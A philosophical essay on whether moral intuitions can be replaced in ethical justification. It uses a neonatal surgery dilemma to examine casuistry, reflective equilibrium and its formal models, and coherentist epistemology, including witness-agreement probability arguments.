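The fallacy is easy to commit with newborns. Suppose two babies need their oesophagus repaired, and both will live to old age if they get the operation. One will have severe cognitive impairment and the other won't. If we think the surgeon should operate on both, we may conclude that cognitive impairment is irrelevant to whether parents may refuse the operation. But this comparison doesn't settle whether impairment is relevant for a baby who will live only a few months. It might be, perhaps because it limits what she can enjoy in that time.

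Kagan concluded that philosophers who reason from cases need some theory of how factors interact. That seems too strong as a general rule for casuists. If this week's baby differs from last week's only in having slightly lower blood pressure, we don't need a theory to reach the same verdict. But the girl with trisomy 18 differs from each of Strong's paradigms in several important ways at once. Nobody can reach a verdict about her from those paradigms without some idea of how poor survival, impairment and pain affect one another's importance.

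### Campbell and Kumar: reasoning from inconsistency

Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give perhaps the best account of how comparing cases can change someone's mind for good reasons. They call it moral consistency reasoning. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, discusses their example of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter in the Second World War. Baalsrud was snow-blind and close to death when he reached a family's door. The family began to nurse him, but the mother decided they had to hand him over because the Nazis would murder them all if they discovered him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Baalsrud's position. She was revolted by the idea of that family surrendering Marius. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and the family decided to help Baalsrud.

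Campbell and Kumar call the mother's two responses practically inconsistent. Two responses to similar cases are inconsistent in this sense when they would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were the same. The mother's responses did not logically contradict each other, since they concerned different people.

They also apply their account to Peter Singer's well-known argument about famine. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins their clothes, but that they may spend money on luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad. In Paulo's description, a person who considers both cases goes through five steps:

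1. She has an immediate response to each case.
2. She notices that the cases are similar but her responses differ, and looks for a difference that might explain this, such as distance.
3. She checks whether distance seems to matter in itself. If it doesn't, she feels the inconsistency and wants to remove it.
4. She revises the response that seems less tenable, or suggests another difference.
5. If she suggests another difference, she constructs a new pair of cases to test it, and begins again.

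For example, she might say that only she can save the drowning child, while many people could feed the starving one. Singer changed the pond case to include other people who do nothing. If she still thinks she must save the child in this version, the presence of other possible helpers doesn't explain the difference between her responses.

The same kind of argument could happen on the newborn's ward. Suppose a surgeon is willing to let the girl's parents refuse the operation. Last month, the surgeon insisted on operating on a baby without trisomy 18 whose chances of survival were just as poor and whose impairment was just as severe. A nurse asks what the difference is. The surgeon can't just cite the diagnosis, since she agrees that a chromosome count doesn't matter in itself. She may say that last month's baby was in less pain. Her colleagues can check the records, and if both babies were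 in the same amount of pain, she has to find another difference or change her mind about one of the cases.

This is clearly reasoning, because the surgeon has to state something others can test and may have to give up a judgement she was sure of. She and the nurse don't need to agree on any moral theory. The argument can even be useful to someone who distrusts all intuitions about cases, because it can show that at least one of the surgeon's decisions was wrong without assuming which one.

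To decide between the two judgements, however, the surgeon needs to trust one more than the other. Marius's mother could have kept her original decision and concluded that the family in Oslo should surrender her son too. Her new judgement about Jan was justified only if she had better grounds for thinking that the family should protect Marius, and in the story those grounds are her revulsion at the alternative. People also rely on intuition when they check whether a proposed difference between cases matters. A person who feels strongly that distance matters in itself will see no inconsistency in Singer's cases.

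Paulo points out that the method works only when there are two similar cases and conflicting responses to them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. The student had good reasons for both choices and could make only one, but he had not responded inconsistently to similar cases. The newborn's physicians may also be unable to use the method if they have never treated a baby like her. Paulo suggests combining consistency reasoning with analogies, and drawing tentative rules from the results to guide later decisions. He compares this to how judges build up the common law.

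### Do principles avoid the problem?

Arras objects that casuists already need norms to decide which cases belong together. This seems to support the view that casuistry leaves too much to intuition and that the physicians should go back to principles. But Paul Cudney, who has compared casuistry with Beauchamp and Childress's principle-based approach, replies that people who use principles have the same difficulty.

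Cudney first separates two questions that Arras might be asking. One is what causes people to group cases as they do, which a psychologist could answer, just as an engineer could explain how a thermostat distinguishes warm rooms from cold ones. The other is what justifies them in grouping cases that way. If casuists always needed a further norm to justify this, they would face the regress that Kant described for rules.

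But a physician who accepts the principle "do no harm" doesn't have a further principle for every judgement that something is harmful. She also doesn't need one to infer that a harmful operation is pro tanto wrong. When two specified norms conflict, she doesn't always appeal to a third to choose between them. If she may rely on judgement at these points, it is hard to see why a casuist may not rely on it to decide that two babies are alike in the relevant ways.

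Cudney's reply convincingly answers the charge that only casuists depend on unargued judgements. But it doesn't help anyone who hoped that comparing cases would let them do without such judgements. A physician may think, without any further reason, that the girl's awareness matters more than her short life expectancy. She can express this by saying that the girl is more like the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome, or by writing a norm that requires surgery for conscious babies. She has the same grounds for both, though her colleagues may find one easier to discuss.

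## Where do intuitions enter reflective equilibrium?

A physician can reason from both cases and principles. In reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice*, people revise their judgements and principles in light of each other until the two agree.

Rawls took the idea of reflective equilibrium partly from Nelson Goodman, who had asked how we can justify the rules of logic. As Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) explain in *Reflective Equilibrium*, Goodman thought that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. He admitted that this was circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

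### Choosing judgements and proposing principles

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgements. A surgeon's view about the newborn doesn't count as one if she formed it during a shouting match with the parents or stands to be paid for the operation.

The person then looks for principles that would account for her judgements. Principles are general, but considered judgements can be general too. Brun (2013), in *Reflective Equilibrium Without Intuitions?*, suggests that they differ in the role they play. A judgement, which he calls a commitment, is something a person accepts to some degree, while a principle is part of a system meant to account for what she accepts. The same statement, such as "Relieve patients' pain", could be both.

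Rawls also excluded judgements in which a person has little confidence. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks this was a mistake. Suppose one principle implies ten verdicts, and a physician finds each of them slightly plausible. A rival principle implies one verdict she is sure of and nine she doesn't find plausible at all. If only confident judgements count, the rival wins by one verdict to none. Knight seems right that this is a bad way to choose, because ten weak judgements might outweigh a strong one, and the physician can't weigh them if she has already excluded them.

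### A revision in each direction

Suppose the newborn's physician begins with three considered judgements:

- The parents of the anencephalic infant may refuse surgery.
- Doctors should operate on the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome even though his parents refuse.
- Parents may refuse surgery for any baby with trisomy 18.

The physician proposes the principle that parents may refuse surgery for a baby who will probably die within a year. Then a colleague describes a baby with a fatal muscle disease who will probably die at ten months. A short operation would let him spend those months in comfort, and without it he will be in pain throughout. Under the principle his parents may refuse the operation, but the physician is sure that they may not. She keeps her judgement and changes the principle, which now allows parents to refuse surgery unless it would probably do their baby more good than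 harm.

The new principle conflicts with her judgement about trisomy 18. Some babies with a mosaic form of the syndrome have a good chance of living for years, and an operation might do them far more good than harm. She could add an exception for trisomy 18, but she can't think of anything about the diagnosis itself that would justify one. She also remembers that she picked up this judgement when hospitals hardly ever operated on such babies. So she keeps the principle and gives up the judgement.

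Her principle now agrees with her remaining judgements. It doesn't tell her what to do about the girl, since she still has to decide whether surgery would do the girl more good than harm. She had reasons for giving up her judgement about trisomy 18, and a colleague could check them. But she didn't derive her judgement about the baby in pain from a principle, and it was strong enough to overturn the only principle she had. If she has no further argument for that judgement, an intuition is clearly providing some of the justification.

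### From narrow to wide

At this point, the physician has reached at most a narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles match her initial judgements after minor revisions. Rawls and Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the method after him, both preferred a wide reflective equilibrium. According to Knight's encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, this requires the person to also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, society and the nature of persons. She may revise any of her judgements.

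The physician might consider the rival principle that doctors should always do what is best for the baby, regardless of what the parents want. She would have to think about what parental authority is for, how much pain newborns feel after an operation, and whether a few months of life can be good for someone who has no concept of the future.

Some background theories are more abstract. Rawls assumed that people are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a harm to another. According to Kauppinen and Hirvelä, Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people matter less, which supports utilitarian principles that let one person's gain compensate for another's loss. Someone deciding whether to accept those principles therefore has a reason to think about personal identity.

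People can also revise background theories that conflict with their moral beliefs. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman called Oona who believes that hard work deserves a reward. She also believes that determinism is true and that nobody is morally responsible for anything, which makes it hard to see how anyone could deserve a reward. Oona trusts her moral beliefs more than her metaphysics, so she is willing to revise the metaphysics. She then comes across the argument that people can be entitled to things without deserving them, and changes her moral belief to say only that hard work entitles people to a reward.

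Michael DePaul thought people could properly change their moral views even when no inconsistency forced them to, and that experiences as well as arguments could change those views. Knight agrees, and suggests that a white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women to correct the limits of his experience. Similarly, a physician who has met children with trisomy 18 only in intensive care might spend an afternoon with a family who are raising one. She might come away thinking the child's life is good, although nobody has given her an argument. This seems a sensible way to correct a bias, but it gives intuition more influence over her conclusions.

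### Daniels's independence requirement

Widening the equilibrium adds no support if the new beliefs depend on the old ones. Suppose the physician defends a parent's right to refuse surgery with the theory that newborn babies have no interest in staying alive. If her only ground for this theory is her judgement that the girl's parents may refuse, she has used the same judgement twice, and the theory gives it no further support.

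Daniels therefore required background theories to support a principle on grounds that are at least partly independent of the judgements the principle was meant to fit. The theory about newborns would meet this requirement if the physician had taken it from a general account of why death is bad and had tested that account on cases involving adults and animals.

D. W. Haslett objected that people could meet the requirement artificially, by holding back some of their judgements when they choose principles and using them later to support a background theory. Knight replies that the requirement already forbids this, because a judgement that supports the principle can't count again in favour of the theory. DePaul thought the requirement unnecessary, since anyone who invented a theory to suit her judgements wouldn't really be following the method.

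But people can do this without noticing. Another of Daniels's reasons for the requirement was that a principle might fit all the physician's judgements by accident, just as a scientific generalisation can fit every observation so far without being a law. An accident is less likely if an independent theory also supports the principle. She could get some of the same protection by testing the principle on many more cases, and it would be sensible to do both.

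The requirement makes a background theory independent of certain judgements, but the theory can still depend on others. The physician's account of why death is bad probably relies on other moral judgements, such as that a painless early death is usually a loss to the person who dies. Going from narrow to wide equilibrium therefore makes her conclusions depend on more intuitions, so one bad intuition is less likely to decide the result.

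### Scoring a position

All of this leaves "agreement" between judgements and principles rather vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, made it exact with a formal model of narrow equilibrium. A position in their model consists of a set of commitments and a theory, which is a set of principles. They score it with the formula

Score = (wₐ × account) + (wₛ × systematicity) + (wf × faithfulness)

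where the three weights add up to 1. In their main examples, account has a weight of 0.35, systematicity 0.55 and faithfulness 0.10.

- **Account** is how well the theory fits the current commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts or fails to imply a commitment, and falls less when the theory implies something the person hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity** is higher when a theory has few principles and many consequences. Any theory with a single principle gets the maximum of 1.
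- **Faithfulness** is how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones. It falls when the person drops or reverses an initial commitment, but adding new commitments costs nothing.

Account and faithfulness both equal 1 − x², where x is the total penalty divided by the number of questions in the topic. Systematicity is also 1 − x², but there x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory.

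Beisbart and colleagues use an example with seven sentences that have no content. We can give them some:

1. Doctors should do whatever is best for the baby.
2. Doctors should do whatever the parents want.
3. They should operate on an abandoned baby who would do well afterwards.
4. They should operate on the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome although his parents refuse.
5. They should not perform a painful and useless operation that the parents refuse.
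6. They should perform a painful and useless operation if the parents demand it.
7. If two treatments are equally good for the baby, they should use the one the parents prefer.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5, and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7, and the denial of 4. A doctor can't consistently accept both 1 and 2, because they conflict over the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome.

Suppose a doctor starts out accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are jointly inconsistent. There are two obvious ways to repair her commitments. She could adopt "do what is best for the baby" as her only principle and accept everything that follows from it, or she could do the same with "do what the parents want". Either way, her theory would fit her new commitments perfectly and have only one principle, so account and systematicity would both be 1.

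If she chooses the baby's good, she reverses one initial commitment, the one about doing whatever parents want. Her faithfulness is 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980. If she chooses the parents' wishes, she has to reverse her judgement about the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome and drop the one about the abandoned baby, who has no parents to consult. Her faithfulness is then 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.918.

| Only principle | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
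|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what is best for the baby | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Do what the parents want | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

The baby's good scores slightly higher. But if we give faithfulness no weight and raise the other two weights so that they add up to 1, both positions score exactly 1. Some much stranger positions do too. For example, the doctor could take as her only principle that she needn't operate on the abandoned baby and accept what follows from that, although she began with the opposite view. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, make the general point that without some respect for the initial commitments, people could reach equilibrium trivially by picking any theory and adjusting everything else to fit it.

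The doctor's initial commitments would still affect the route she took. In the model, a person finds the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The doctor's initial commitments fit the baby's good much better than the parents' wishes, with account scores of about 0.95 and 0.83. So even with no weight on faithfulness, she would end up with the baby's good, but she could no longer say that it was the better result.

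Beisbart and colleagues mention two reasons for valuing faithfulness to initial commitments. The commitments might have some credibility of their own, or they might just keep the person from changing the subject. If the doctor stays close to her initial judgements only for the second reason, to stay on the subject of how babies should be treated, the fact that she started with them is no evidence that they are true.

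The weights also need defending. In another example, a person starts with sentences 3 to 7, and the two single-principle positions tie. In Beisbart and colleagues' simulation, she first adopts two principles, to do what the parents want and to operate on the abandoned baby. She then drops the second principle because the theory is simpler without it, and finally drops her judgement that doctors should save this baby, though nobody has given her a moral reason to doubt it. Many people would think she has given up too much for simplicity, and to defend the weights against them she would need a judgement about how much simplicity matters in ethics.

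In the basic model, every commitment also counts equally, so the doctor can't keep her judgment about the abandoned baby on the grounds that she is especially sure of it. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add.

### Results from later simulations

In the model, the process always stops and no step lowers the score, but the person may not reach the best position available. In 500 simulations from random starting commitments, 95% of runs ended at a position with the highest possible score.

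In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model to simulate whether people who follow the method end up agreeing. Although every individual in the model was certain to reach an equilibrium, they found it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe several further studies. Andreas Freivogel used the 2021 model and found that one person who repeats the process often, but not always, reaches the same result. People with different initial views reached the same result much less often, but their final positions were closer together than their initial ones and less often incompatible. Richard Lohse used a variant in which people can't survey every possible theory and have to revise their views step by step. He found that people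 with different moral outlooks were more likely to agree on a conception of justice when more of those outlooks implied it.

In a later simulation, Baumgaertner and Lassiter let people tell one another their verdicts, and members of groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on the same principle. They used other people's verdicts to break ties between their own initial verdict and their current rule. Such agreement may be useful to a hospital, but it is weak evidence that the principle is correct, since a mistake could spread through a group in the same way.

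These results suggest that the morality the method produces depends on what people put in, but they don't show that people have to put in intuitions. The 2021 model treats "operate on the abandoned baby" the same way whether the doctor inferred it from a theory, heard it from a colleague or just found it obvious.

### Are the starting points intuitions?

Some philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as a modest kind of foundationalism. Their main argument is that only what a person finds credible can change her position. However elegant a theory is, she should reject it if she can't accept what it implies. DePaul, whom Brun quotes, thought that inference can transfer the appearance of truth from one belief to another but can't create it. So a person's revisions ultimately depend on what seems true to her on its own. This foundationalism is modest because she may later reject any of her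 starting points.

T. M. Scanlon suggested something similar when he called the method "a level playing field of intuitive justification", on which judgements and principles of every degree of generality compete. He was answering the complaint that the method is empty because its users can absorb any argument. Scanlon accepted much of this but pointed out that the method rules out deciding in advance that one class of considered judgements is already justified, or that another class doesn't count.

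If Scanlon is right, a defender of the weak form of the replacement claim can't follow the method if she refuses from the start to consider judgements about particular cases. She could still reject them all later, if she concluded from a background theory that they were unreliable.

Brun denies that the starting points have to be intuitions. People can begin with commitments they got from perception, memory or testimony, or inferred from a theory they worked out earlier. A utilitarian, for example, might accept a controversial verdict only because it follows from her theory, and then take this verdict into a new round of reflection. People also have intuitions that are not commitments. A Kantian who has concluded that lying is always wrong may find that a particular lie still seems permissible. If he is convinced that this impression is mistaken, he doesn't have to count it against his theory.

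But Brun thinks that some commitments must have initial credibility, which doesn't come from their fit with the rest of the system. Otherwise coherence would have to create justification from commitments with no credibility of their own. He calls his view intuitionist only in the minimal sense that justification doesn't come entirely from inference. Inference is still necessary, because a commitment isn't justified until it follows from the system.

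Rettig (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that considered judgements are always inferential. He thinks the method is coherentist, and that coherentists can't consistently allow any belief to have non-inferential justification. He then explains how even the first judgements can be inferential. Suppose the physician judges calmly, and with nothing to gain, that doctors should operate on the baby in pain. According to Rettig, she bases this judgement partly on background beliefs, such as the belief that calm and impartial judgements are more reliable.

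Rettig is right that such beliefs can support a judgement. But they can't explain why the physician thinks that doctors *should* operate, because they would support the opposite verdict just as well if she had reached it equally calmly. To get from "my calm judgements are reliable" to "doctors should operate", she also needs the premise that she calmly judged that they should. So her reasoning relies on a judgement she had already made, and Rettig hasn't shown that she inferred that judgement from anything. He has described a good reason to trust some intuitions, but he hasn't shown how to do without them.

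Knight finds a mixture of foundationalism and coherentism in reflective equilibrium. He imagines two complete packages of judgements, principles and background theories that contradict one another. Each is perfectly coherent, and nothing outside them favours either. After full reflection, a person believes everything in one package and rejects the other. Coherence can't explain why she should prefer the package she accepts, so Knight concludes that her believing it provides some of the justification. He also thinks that coherence can sometimes decide between beliefs she finds equally attractive, when one set explains her views much better than a collection of unconnected beliefs does.

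The example shows that coherence alone can't determine which package the person should accept. It is less clear that her believing one package justifies it. Her belief explains why she accepts that package, but someone else might follow the same procedure and accept the other. Richard Brandt would say that neither has yet given a reason to think the starting beliefs are credible.

### Which disagreements are real?

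Much of the argument about whether considered judgements are intuitions is verbal. If "intuition" means whatever a person finds credible before she starts using reflective equilibrium, the method begins with intuitions. If it means a moral judgement that she hasn't inferred, only some of her starting points are intuitions. Brun and the people he criticises could agree on every fact about the physician's reasoning and still use the word differently.

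The labels "foundationalist" and "coherentist" cause similar trouble. Beisbart and Brun accept what epistemologists call weak foundationalism, on which some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, but not enough for full justification without support from others. Kauppinen and Hirvelä also think the best version of the method is weakly foundationalist, and they say that people who adopt it have effectively abandoned coherentism. Knight's mixed view is similar. All these philosophers let both starting points and coherence contribute to justification. Rettig's disagreement with them about the method is real, because he thinks it has no room for non-inferential justification, though he takes no side on whether beliefs can have such justification outside it.

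Philosophers also disagree about whether a moral judgement can be justified by itself. Suppose a nurse is certain that it would be wrong to let a baby suffer for fun, but her other moral beliefs are incoherent. On Brun's account, if reflective equilibrium is necessary for justification, her belief isn't fully justified. Robert Audi would say that an intuition like this can be justified without support from a system. Kauppinen and Hirvelä make a similar point about bombing harmless civilians, which they think a person can know to be wrong even if she also accepts a misguided moral theory. Audi, Kauppinen and Hirvelä seem right about these easy cases, since it would be odd if the nurse had to sort out her views on taxation before she could be justified in objecting to cruelty.

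The important disagreement for the replacement claim is about where initial credibility comes from in ethics. Brun shows that a person's starting points can come from testimony or an earlier theory, but often we can then ask where that source got its credibility. If the physician learned from a teacher that babies' pain matters, or inferred it from an earlier theory, we can ask what justified the teacher or made the theory credible. She can perceive that a baby is in pain, but she still has to judge that the pain counts against an operation.

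Beisbart and Brun themselves allow that intuitions may turn out to be necessary in ethics, even though the method in general doesn't require them. They are probably right. The main alternative, which Sparks defended, is that non-moral facts can justify moral beliefs directly, but people who take this view still have to recognise that the facts are morally relevant.

Brun's distinction between initial credibility and justification doesn't help the replacement claim, according to which intuitions play no part in justification. If the physician's belief would be unjustified without the credibility that an intuition gives it, the intuition contributes to the belief's justification, even if a great deal of other support is also needed.

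## Can coherence justify beliefs that have no credibility of their own?

Most defenders of reflective equilibrium discussed so far give a person's starting judgements a little credibility before asking how well they fit together, whereas a pure coherentist gives them none. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, coherentism is a minority position among epistemologists, and moral epistemology is probably the only field where it is widely accepted. If coherentism is right, a moral belief can get all its justification from its relations to other beliefs, without an intuition as a foundation.

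David Brink defended coherentism about ethics in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Sayre-McCord, in *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, holds that a person's belief is justified only if it coheres with their other beliefs, and that the better it coheres, the more justified it is.

### Support in many directions

In a chain of reasons, support runs one way, from the last reason to the conclusion, but in a coherent system it can run in many directions. The newborn's physician may believe that surgeons should not cause a baby pain that does the baby no good. This belief supports her verdict that a painful and useless operation last month was wrong, and that verdict, together with others like it, supports the belief. Both also fit her views about what newborns feel and what medicine is for.

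Sayre-McCord points out that coherentists can use non-moral beliefs in this way even if no set of facts supports a moral conclusion by itself. The facts about newborns' pain bear on the operation because the physician has moral beliefs that make them relevant.

Brink gave a special role to second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about when one's other beliefs are likely to be true. Knight explains that coherentists like Brink think moral beliefs alone are not enough for justification. The physician might believe that she judges badly after a night shift, and well when she is rested and has imagined the case from the parents' side. If she formed her view about the girl on a quiet afternoon, that belief about her own judgment gives her a reason to trust it.

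Sayre-McCord calls a set of beliefs minimally coherent if the evidence within it doesn't count, on balance, against any of its members. The set becomes more coherent as its members support one another more strongly and as it takes in more beliefs. Hardly anyone's beliefs are minimally coherent as a whole, so he looks for the most coherent subset of them and counts only the beliefs in that subset as justified.

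Suppose the physician believes that children with trisomy 18 never enjoy anything. She also believes that the girl settles when her mother holds her, that several families have described their children laughing, and that these families are honest. The most coherent subset of her beliefs probably leaves out the first, which would make it unjustified, however sure she feels.

Coherentists can allow that people have moral intuitions. Sayre-McCord compares them to the belief a man forms, on turning his head, that there is a dog at his feet. The man hasn't inferred this, but he is justified in believing it because beliefs of this kind have proved reliable in the past. If he feels certain that he is about to win the lottery, as he has wrongly felt before, he has good reason to distrust the feeling. In both cases, whether the new belief is justified depends on how it fits with his other beliefs.

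### Stopping the regress

*Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout, distinguishes two coherentist responses to the regress argument. Linear coherentists accept chains of reasons that loop back to where they started. Holistic coherentists think that a belief's justification depends on the coherence of the whole system it belongs to, so they don't have to say where a chain ends.

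Sayre-McCord prefers to stop the chain of reasons. He calls a belief *permissively* justified if the person has, on balance, no reason to reject it, and *positively* justified if she has, on balance, a reason to hold it. He argues that a belief that is only permissively justified can still give positive support to another. The physician's reasons may therefore end with "suffering is bad", even if none of her other beliefs support it, as long as nothing counts against it. He doesn't think this makes the belief a foundation, because it would lose its status if she acquired evidence against it.

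It seems odd that a belief with no support could support anything. We don't think hunches and superstitions justify the conclusions people draw from them. Sayre-McCord answers that people usually have reason to distrust their wild hunches, and that a hunch they have reason to distrust is not even permissively justified.

He also challenges foundationalists to say which unopposed beliefs can give support and which can't. If the difference lies in something the person can't know about, such as what caused the belief, two people with the same evidence could differ in how justified they are simply because a virtual reality machine is deceiving one of them. If the person does know about the difference, it gives her a reason for or against the belief, so the belief is no longer merely unopposed.

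Sayre-McCord suggests that beliefs with no positive justification in isolation can form a justified set once they are related in the right way, just as worthless parts can make up a valuable whole. This is a good challenge, but he doesn't explain how relating the beliefs creates support, or why evidence should behave like the wholes for which this may be true.

Even if Sayre-McCord is right, he hasn't replaced moral intuition. The physician's belief that suffering is bad is a moral intuition, because she didn't infer it. He denies that it has any justification independent of her other beliefs, but it still helps justify her verdict.

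### Brandt's objection and the random killer

Brandt required some beliefs to be credible to begin with, because a person's moral beliefs might be consistent and still be fictional. The chapters of a well-plotted novel also fit together and help to explain one another, but no reader concludes that the events took place.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrate the objection with the judgement that people are morally required to kill at random. Suppose a man makes this judgement when he is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain. It meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement, because they concern how a person judges and not what he concludes. The man then finds a principle that fits his judgement, gives up whatever conflicts with it, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Hardly anyone would say that he is now justified in believing that he ought to kill strangers.

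One response is to let only justified judgements into reflective equilibrium. Knight doubts that this is wise, because people may have little evidence even for moral judgements that they hold firmly. As Scanlon pointed out, the method also rules out deciding in advance which judgements are justified. And if someone could identify the justified judgements beforehand, those judgements would have the credibility from outside reflective equilibrium that Brandt said they need.

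Knight compares the random killer to a scientist who is determined to believe in creationism whatever she finds. If she follows every scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions, we don't blame the procedures. The comparison is fair, but it supports Brandt. We criticise the scientist because she disregards fossils and measurements, which are credible whether or not they fit her system. To criticise the killer in the same way, we need moral evidence that he has disregarded.

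On Sayre-McCord's view, the man is justified in his belief only if he holds it because his evidence supports it. If he holds it out of fear or prejudice, he isn't justified, however well it fits his other beliefs. But Sayre-McCord accepts that someone could grow up in such a distorted environment that the evidence available to him supported repugnant views. That person would be justified in holding them, although they would be false and we would have reason to stop him from acting on them.

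This is less shocking than it sounds if "justified" means only that the man has responded properly to the evidence he has. But when the newborn's physicians ask whether their view about surgery is justified, they want some reason to think it is more likely to be right than the opposite view.

### Two witnesses

Coherentists can draw a promising analogy with witnesses who agree. Suppose the police separately interview two people about a robbery. Neither is very trustworthy, and they haven't spoken to each other, but both accuse the same man. Their agreement seems much better evidence than either accusation alone. Perhaps coherence can similarly strengthen the case for beliefs that are doubtful on their own.

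Suppose that before anyone speaks, the probability that the man is guilty is 1/10, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each witness is three times as likely to accuse him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The first accusation triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 1/4. The second triples them again to 9 to 9, a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose that each witness is equally likely to accuse the man whether or not he is guilty. Each accusation then multiplies the odds of his guilt by one, so the odds don't change.

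| Each accusation, if he is guilty | No accusations | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Equally likely | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

In the second row, two hundred agreeing witnesses would be no better than two. Agreement can increase whatever credibility the witnesses have, but here it can't create any. C. I. Lewis held in 1946 that coherent reports need some credibility of their own, as *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains, and he applied the same point to memories. Huemer used a simple model of two witnesses as an objection to coherentism, and recalls it in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*

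Erik Olsson, another critic, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* that most influential coherentists have responded by giving a special role to some beliefs that are close to experience. Depending on that role, their theories often count as weak foundationalism, the view that Beisbart and Brun accept.

The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the man is guilty, one accusation doesn't make the other any more or less likely. If the second witness only repeats what he heard from the first, his accusation leaves the probability at 1/4.

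Moral judgements often fail this condition. Two physicians who trained at a hospital that never operated on babies with trisomy 18 may agree about the girl because they had the same teachers. One person's judgements are even less independent, since they come from the same upbringing and she revises them to fit together. A detective who let witnesses rewrite their statements until they matched could not cite the match as evidence. The physician's final beliefs may well be better than her first ones, but she needs to point to the reasons for her revisions, not just to the agreement among her beliefs.

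Dropping the assumption of independence can also help coherentists. In *Weak bayesian coherentism*, Huemer (2007) argued that coherentists can reject assumptions behind the results that count against their view. He derived a general condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can together make a claim more probable.

A case with ten equally likely suspects shows how this can happen. There is a 1/10 chance that both witnesses always tell the truth and a 9/10 chance that both are liars, each of whom independently picks one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If one witness accuses a particular man, the police learn nothing about whether he is guilty. The chance of the accusation is 1/10 if he is guilty, because only a truthful witness would accuse him. It is also 1/10 if he is innocent, because the witness must be a liar (9/10) who happens to pick him (1/9).

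But two liars are unlikely to pick the same innocent man. If the man is guilty, the chance that both accuse him is 1/10. If he is innocent, it is 9/10 × 1/9 × 1/9, or 1/90. Their joint accusation is therefore nine times as likely if he is guilty, which raises the probability of his guilt from 1/10 to 1/2.

So agreement can sometimes turn individually worthless reports into good evidence. However, the police had to know that the witnesses might be truthful and that liars would not have settled on the same story. A coherentist about ethics would need similar assumptions about moral beliefs, and the second is doubtful because mistaken moral beliefs often support one another. For example, someone who despises strangers may also believe that they are lazy, that lazy people deserve little, and that generosity towards them is weakness.

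In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche argues that coherentists can accept that witnesses need individual credibility. Coherentists deny that any belief has non-inferential justification, but they can still allow that a single report or belief makes its content more likely to be true. That makes coherentism compatible with the witness calculation. But coherentists who accept this also concede Brandt's main point, since this credibility doesn't come from coherence.

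### Do the replies grant the point?

Norman Daniels replied that critics were asking too soon for an explanation of why moral judgements are reliable. They had compared moral judgements with reports of observations, whose reliability we can partly explain by describing light and the eye. Daniels thought moral judgements were more like theoretical statements, because people readily give reasons for them. He also compared ethics with early science, when people relied on observations they could not yet explain. He thought we may understand what moral facts are once we are closer to a wide reflective equilibrium, and only then could we explain why our judgements about them are reliable.

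Daniels doesn't deny that considered judgements need credibility, but he postpones explaining it. In *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, Fanselow (2011) finds this kind of "promissory note" unsatisfying. Early astronomers could test their observations without any theory of the eye, by predicting an eclipse and seeing whether it happened. The physicians have no comparable way to find out whether the girl's pain matters more than a few extra months of life.

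Brink's second-order beliefs now seem to supply the explanation. The physician trusts her considered judgements because she made them calmly and impartially, and she believes that such judgements are usually right. But that belief needs support too. Researchers who know the correct doses can show that tired doctors make more mistakes in calculating them. To show that tired doctors also make more moral mistakes, researchers would have to know which moral judgements are mistaken.

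So the physician's trust in calm moral judgement partly depends on moral judgements that she already accepts. If those were credible to begin with, Brink has granted Brandt's point. If they were not, he has only made the system larger. Brandt can object to the larger system too, because the random killer might also believe that he judges best when he is calm.

Sayre-McCord denies that beliefs need initial credibility. He thinks the objection confuses what it is for a belief to be justified with what justifies it. According to the theory of expected utility, a choice is rational if it gives the best expected results by the person's own preferences. But a woman takes an umbrella because it may rain, not for the additional reason that taking it maximises her expected utility. Similarly, the physician's reason for opposing surgery is that it would hurt the girl for little benefit. The coherence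 of the physician's beliefs measures how strongly such reasons support her view, and he agrees that coherence itself is no reason to think the view true.

The witness calculation doesn't refute him, because he never claimed that agreement is evidence. But although he refuses to call the starting beliefs credible in themselves, he lets people reason from them much as if they were, by treating the content of any unopposed belief as evidence for other beliefs. The police would be doing something similar if they relied on every accusation until they found a reason not to.

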